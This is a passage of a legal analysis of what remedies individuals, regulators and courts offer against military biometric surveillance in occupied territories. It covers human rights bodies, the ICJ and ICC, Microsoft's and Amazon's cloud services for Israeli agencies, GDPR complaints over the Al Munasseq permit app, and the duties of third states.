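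### Human rights bodies

The Human Rights Committee hears individuals' complaints only against states that have joined the first Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Israel and the United States have not joined, so neither the woman in Hebron nor an Iraqi whose iris scan the Pentagon still holds can complain to the Committee. The Committee can question Israel about face databases when it reviews the reports that every party to the Covenant must submit, but Israel usually answers that the Covenant does not apply in the West Bank.

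Russia joined the protocol in 1991 and still belongs to it, so the woman in Melitopol can complain. She would first have to try the Russian courts, unless she could show that they offered no effective remedy. The Committee could find a violation and call on Russia to delete her data and change its rules, but it has no means of enforcing that decision.

The European Court of Human Rights would have been the stronger choice for her. It can judge Russia only for what it did up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention, but her screening is covered because it took place about a month earlier. A new application would almost certainly be too late, though, because applicants have only four months after the final domestic decision, or after the event itself if no domestic remedy exists.

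A woman who applied in time would have an easy case on the law, since the court has already held that filtration violated the right to private life. It could award her compensation and indicate that Russia should delete the record. But in June 2022 Russia passed a law under which it does not carry out the court's judgments that became final after 15 March that year. The Council of Europe's governments still monitor compliance, but they have little leverage over Russia because they have already expelled it.

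### The International Court of Justice

Only states can bring cases to the ICJ, and neither woman could make her government bring one about her file. The court can hear cases only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Israel has not accepted it in general, and it excluded the court's jurisdiction when it joined the treaty against racial discrimination. Ukraine was able to sue Russia under that treaty over Russia's treatment of people in Crimea, but in January 2024 the judges rejected most of the claims.

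If a state refuses to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the General Assembly can still ask the court for an advisory opinion. It did this for the July 2024 opinion on Israel's presence in the Palestinian territory. The court concluded that this presence is unlawful, that Israel must end it as rapidly as possible, and that Israel owes reparation to the people it has harmed. Reparation includes returning assets taken from Palestinians and their institutions since 1967, including "archives and documents".

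Those words only partly help the woman in Hebron. They could cover civil records that the army took from a local office, but they fit a face template badly because the army made the template itself, so nobody had possessed it before. Her better argument is that reparation means undoing the effects of an unlawful act as far as possible, which for a file that controlled where she could walk means deleting it. The judges did not discuss this argument, and she cannot enforce an advisory opinion.

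### Could an officer go to prison?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains no crime of surveillance and doesn't list collective punishment as a war crime. In Scenario 35, the invented occupation with the leaked note, an ICC prosecutor therefore could not charge State A's commanders with the breach that the analysis found most likely.

For most biometric collection, a prosecutor would have to prove a different crime and show how the surveillance contributed to it. The most plausible is persecution, which the Statute defines as intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of their group's identity. A database that contains only Palestinians might meet part of this definition. But the persecution must also be connected to another listed act, such as murder or imprisonment, or to another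 crime within the court's jurisdiction, and be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Apartheid, which several campaign groups accuse Israel of, requires inhumane acts committed to maintain one racial group's domination over another. Scanning faces at a turnstile would rarely be enough for either charge.

The surveillance matters more as evidence. If officers searched a face database for everyone who attended a rally and then imprisoned them for their politics, the searches would help prove that the officers chose their victims by political group and followed a plan. An officer who knowingly detained innocent people based on unreliable matches might also be charged with unlawful confinement, a war crime.

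The ICC has jurisdiction over crimes committed in the Palestinian territory and in Ukraine, even though Israel and Russia have not joined it. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over starvation, murder, persecution and other inhumane acts in Gaza. The court relies on states to make arrests. It can imprison a convicted person and order them to pay reparations to victims, but it can't order an army to delete records. Prosecutors might even want the army to preserve them until the trial is over.

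The court can try only individuals, not companies. An employee who supplies the means for a crime is liable under the Statute if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which is hard to prove if they only wanted to make a sale. Some national laws go further. In 2021 French investigating judges charged executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, with complicity in torture. That case also depended on a crime other than the surveillance itself, because opponents of the government said interrogators had tortured them after reading their messages.

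### Why did Microsoft withdraw some of its services?

Microsoft has interrupted part of Israel's surveillance of Palestinians without any court ordering it to. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it (Microsoft, 2025).

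On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Press reports identified the customer as Unit 8200. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith cited the company's terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and did not refer to the law of occupation.

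The case concerned phone calls, but the same terms would apply to a face database. However, the terms are part of a contract between Microsoft and its customer, so residents such as the woman in Hebron, who did not sign it, can't sue if Microsoft fails to enforce it.

Microsoft also enforced its terms without looking at the data, because it does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation. Its reviewers read financial statements, internal documents and messages instead. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. An earlier internal review had cleared the company, partly because "those who knew most told the least", according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably not have enforced its terms.

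Microsoft's later actions suggest that it took the problem seriously. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left in 2026, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators had also examined how other units used the company's services. Fear of legal liability in Europe was one reason for that investigation, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft fires head of Israeli subsidiary and other managers*, which relies on Globes. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company finished its inquiry without changing its factual findings and promised tighter human rights controls on work with national security agencies. The measures include stricter checks before it signs deals with such agencies, according to The Decoder, which also noted that nobody had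 examined the contents of the military data.

A supplier's withdrawal does not delete the data an army has collected. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Changing suppliers takes an army some time and money, but the people whose data it holds may notice no difference.

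### Does European law cover data on European servers?

Unlike a resident, a regulator can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Ekō took internal Microsoft files to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. They alleged that Microsoft's Irish business had unlawfully processed Israeli surveillance data. According to the Irish Examiner, the council represents Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and EU residents who communicate with people there. Including EU residents was a sensible precaution, because the objection that European law protects only people in Europe would not apply to them.

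The complaint asks the commission to investigate and to halt any unlawful processing. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint relies on employees' allegations that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the effectiveness of its inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025).

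A newer complaint deals more directly with biometrics. On 7 December 2026, Ekō and a Dutch group, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act over Al Munasseq, the permit app that HaMoked had challenged in 2020. Palestinians submit fingerprints and photographs through the app when they apply for a permit, and send a selfie with their location switched on to prove that they have returned, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that leaked documents link the app to Microsoft's data centre in Middenmeer.

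Amnesty International's Security Lab analysed technical data and found that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands process requests from the app, including for monitoring and authentication. This is good evidence of where the processing happens, but weaker evidence of face recognition. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the complaint describes a module "likely used" for face recognition, and the groups acknowledge that the most intrusive functions they list are capabilities that nobody has proved to be in use.

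COGAT replied that the app is "entirely voluntary" and that residents can get every service in other ways. A regulator could test that claim by comparing how long people wait for a medical permit with and without the app.

The GDPR protects people whatever their nationality or residence, as long as the processing is in the context of the activities of a company's establishment in the EU. A Palestinian can therefore complain about data processing on a server in Middenmeer. The exclusions for European states' own security and military work do not obviously help Microsoft, a company serving a state outside the EU. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial transfer of data stays under the GDPR even if a foreign state's security agencies might later use the data. Microsoft could reply that its customer here is itself a military body, a situation the court did not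 consider.

The more serious obstacle is the distinction between a controller, which decides why and how to use data, and a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. COGAT appears to be the controller and Microsoft the processor. The right to have data erased applies against the controller. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, a foreign controller does not fall under the GDPR merely because it hires a processor in the EU.

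Microsoft would still have a processor's own duties, such as keeping the data secure, keeping records and warning a customer whose instructions break EU law. The board also warned that the EU must not become a "data haven" for ethically unacceptable processing, but did not say how a regulator should apply that principle. The complainants would have a much stronger case if the leaked documents showed that Microsoft's staff had helped decide what to do with the data, because the regulator could then treat the company as a controller.

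Even if the woman in Hebron won completely, she would get only part of what she wants. The regulator could order Microsoft to stop hosting her photograph but could not make COGAT delete a copy in Israel.

The Dutch authority may not be able to act alone. The Irish commission, which confirmed that it was assessing the first complaint, leads on Microsoft because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland (AFP, 2025). The groups argue that the Dutch authority has direct jurisdiction over a data centre in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR, the Dutch authority would usually have to work through the Irish commission, although it can take temporary measures in an emergency. By December 2026, the Irish commission was waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about parts of Al Munasseq hosted in Ireland.

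Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious infringements, but only 2 per cent for most breaches of a processor's own duties. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Irish commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on companies but collected barely €20 million, because a court has to confirm each fine before the company owes it. An order to stop processing would help residents more than a fine, though a company can challenge that in court too.

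### Amazon and "visibility"

When the Guardian asked Amazon about the 3.5 million photographs in November 2026, a spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into the workloads that customers run in its cloud, The Jerusalem Post reported. The spokesperson added that Amazon respects customers' privacy and does not discuss its relationship with them without their consent. Microsoft similarly told Anadolu that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons".

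There are good reasons for this policy. A hospital that stores patients' scans in the cloud doesn't want Amazon's staff to look at them, and neither do the patients. If cloud companies searched every customer's files for signs of abuse, that would also be a form of mass surveillance.

But a supplier can learn what a customer is doing without opening its files. The leaked documents indicate that the army had told Amazon what the upload was for, as Akram-Boshar (2026) also says in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*. If so, Amazon could have asked whose faces were being uploaded, and whether those people had any say, without seeing a single photograph. The reply about visibility answers the charge that Amazon watched the searches, but not the charge that it knew their purpose.

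Amazon has also restricted Rekognition without inspecting anyone's data. In June 2020 it barred police from using the product's face comparison feature in criminal investigations for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. It could apply a similar rule to armies that control civilians, since the rule would depend on who the customer is.

The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the cloud contract Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021 bars the two companies from cutting off government bodies, even if those bodies break the companies' standard terms. If the report is right, Amazon has less freedom to withdraw a service than Microsoft had.

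European regulators would also find Amazon harder to reach than Microsoft, because the photographs reportedly went to a data centre in Israel. The GDPR could still apply if the processing was part of the activities of an Amazon office in Europe, but no published evidence links a European office to the upload.

### What binds a company?

Ordinary domestic law is the most enforceable. Besides the GDPR, European companies face export rules. A 2021 EU regulation lets authorities require a licence to export surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, even if the technology is not on a control list. The regulation is easier to apply to a shipment of cameras than to a face search that a customer runs on servers already in its own country.

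Contract terms bind only the parties who sign them, but a buyer or seller can write better terms. At the 2025 Tallinn conference, whose programme Kajander and colleagues summarised, Rok Bizjak, a legal adviser to Slovenia's defence ministry, spoke about putting human rights safeguards into procurement contracts for biometric technology. A contract could set deletion dates and require outside audits. In many legal systems, it could also let the people in the database enforce those terms, but few armies would agree to that.

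The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fit the problem best but are not legally binding. Under them, a company should investigate how its business may harm people and prevent harm that it causes or contributes to. If a customer causes the harm and the company's service is directly linked to it, the company should use its influence over the customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A company that says it cannot see a customer's data would therefore have reason to ask more questions before the sale, particularly when the buyer is an army that governs civilians.

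Whether a cloud company contributes to harm or is only linked to it depends on the service. Renting out storage looks like a link, while running the face comparison looks more like a contribution, because Amazon's own model produces the score a soldier might act on. Amazon could fairly answer that the army chooses the photographs, the threshold and what to do after a match. A 2024 EU directive requires the largest companies to do some human rights checks, but it hardly covers what customers do with a service they have bought, and EU governments and lawmakers have since delayed and narrowed it.

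Shareholders can add some pressure. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a proposal for Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026 that the company report on the risks of data centres in countries of human rights concern. Such a report could reveal who uses the servers, but it would not give residents a right to have their data deleted.

### What must other states do?

A state is responsible for a company's conduct only if its officials direct that conduct or the company exercises public powers on the government's behalf. The United States, for example, is not responsible for what Amazon does merely because Amazon is American. But states also have their own duties, which may require them to restrain a company.

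Under the general rule against complicity, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state must not help another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful for the helping state. This would cover a government that gave an occupier a face recognition system knowing that soldiers used it to punish a whole village. It is much less likely to cover a government that failed to notice what a private data centre was hosting. A government finds it harder to say that it did not know after detailed complaints to its regulator and reports in the press, but failing to stop a company is still not the same as helping the occupier.

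Article 1 of the Fourth Geneva Convention goes further by requiring parties "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Convention. The ICRC reads this as a duty to use whatever influence a state reasonably has over other states. The United States rejects that reading and sees no general duty to make others comply. The ICJ took the broader view in its 2004 and 2024 opinions, saying that all parties to the Convention must ensure that Israel complies with it. On that view, the Netherlands must do more about servers in Middenmeer than a state with no connection to them.

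The ICJ's July 2024 opinion adds duties specific to the Palestinian territory. States must not recognise Israel's presence there as lawful or help to maintain it, and they must take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps to maintain it. These duties apply to a service that helps to keep the unlawful situation in place, whether or not a particular scan violates anyone's privacy, so there is no need to prove how the software works.

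A system that protects settlements by controlling Palestinians' movement very probably does. Al Munasseq is a harder case because it is part of the permit system that restricts movement, but patients also use it to ask to reach a hospital. A government that abruptly shut down the app's hosting might hurt the people it meant to help. COGAT's claim that every service is available in other ways weakens this objection, and a regulator could in any case order the selfies and location checks to stop while leaving the application form online.

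Residents and rights groups have tried to enforce such duties in the courts of third states. In February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of the clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of humanitarian law. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the government, not the judges, had to assess that risk, and gave it six weeks to reconsider the export licence. The following month the appeal court refused to order wider limits on arms exports and on trade with settlements, leaving the choice of measures to the government.

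A similar claim about cloud services would be harder to win. A court can tell a minister to review the export licence for fighter parts, but a Dutch data centre doesn't need a licence for each foreign customer. The claimants would therefore have to persuade the judges that the state must intervene in a private contract. They would have a better chance if they asked for something narrower, such as an order that the data protection authority decide their complaint by a fixed date.
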